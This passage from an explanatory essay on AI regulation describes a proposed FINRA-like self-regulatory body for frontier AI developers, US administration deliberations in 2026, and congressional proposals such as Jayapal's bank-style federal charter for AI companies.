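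A comparison with aviation can also support a much lighter approach. Jay Clayton, whom President Trump put in charge of AI policy in October, compared AI with aviation because the government had promoted both flying and safety. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he thinks existing product liability and consumer protection laws can deal with harms from AI.

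### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers must join and fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out how a similar body could work for AI. Google and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, have backed versions of the idea.

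The rules in Thomas's design would apply to any company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations. Staff would examine the whole life of a model, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. The body could order extra testing, while its government supervisor could suspend a model or impose large fines. The body could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress does not allow for civil servants. The money would come from a charge on companies that provide computing power.

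The industry might write lenient rules for itself. To guard against this, Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board, as at FINRA, where they outnumber industry members 12 to 10. He also expects each developer to want strict scrutiny of its rivals. That may be true of a rule that hurts one company more than another, but all developers could gain from a rule that is lenient for everyone.

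*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, which sets out the same model, argues that competition prevents safety, because a company that spends more time on safety releases its models later and may lose customers and investors. Grading one developer does not address this problem. A body with authority over the whole industry could reduce the disadvantage to careful developers by requiring all developers to pass the same tests.

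The proposal is mostly about who should examine developers and says much less about how to score them. It is compatible with bank-style ratings, since examiners at the proposed body could grade developers on capital, asset quality, liquidity and sensitivity.

The plan came closest to adoption in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a version under the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body.

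By early December the administration appeared not to have announced one. In September it had instead chosen a voluntary accord with the leading companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Clayton's group has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to AI's risks, according to The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. If that period began when Trump announced the appointment on 4 October, it ends on 1 February 2027.

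Thomas thinks the full version needs a new law, though the president could sponsor a voluntary version in the meantime. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill that would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to push for laws on frontier safety, but considers their scope and timing uncertain under a divided government.

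Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act borrows more directly from banking by requiring AI companies to hold a federal charter, much as national banks do. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a framework that she has not yet introduced as a bill. Executives would certify their company's safety every quarter, under penalty of perjury, and each charter would need renewal every 10 years. If capability kept doubling every four months, it would double 30 times in that period, so nearly all supervision would have to happen between renewals.
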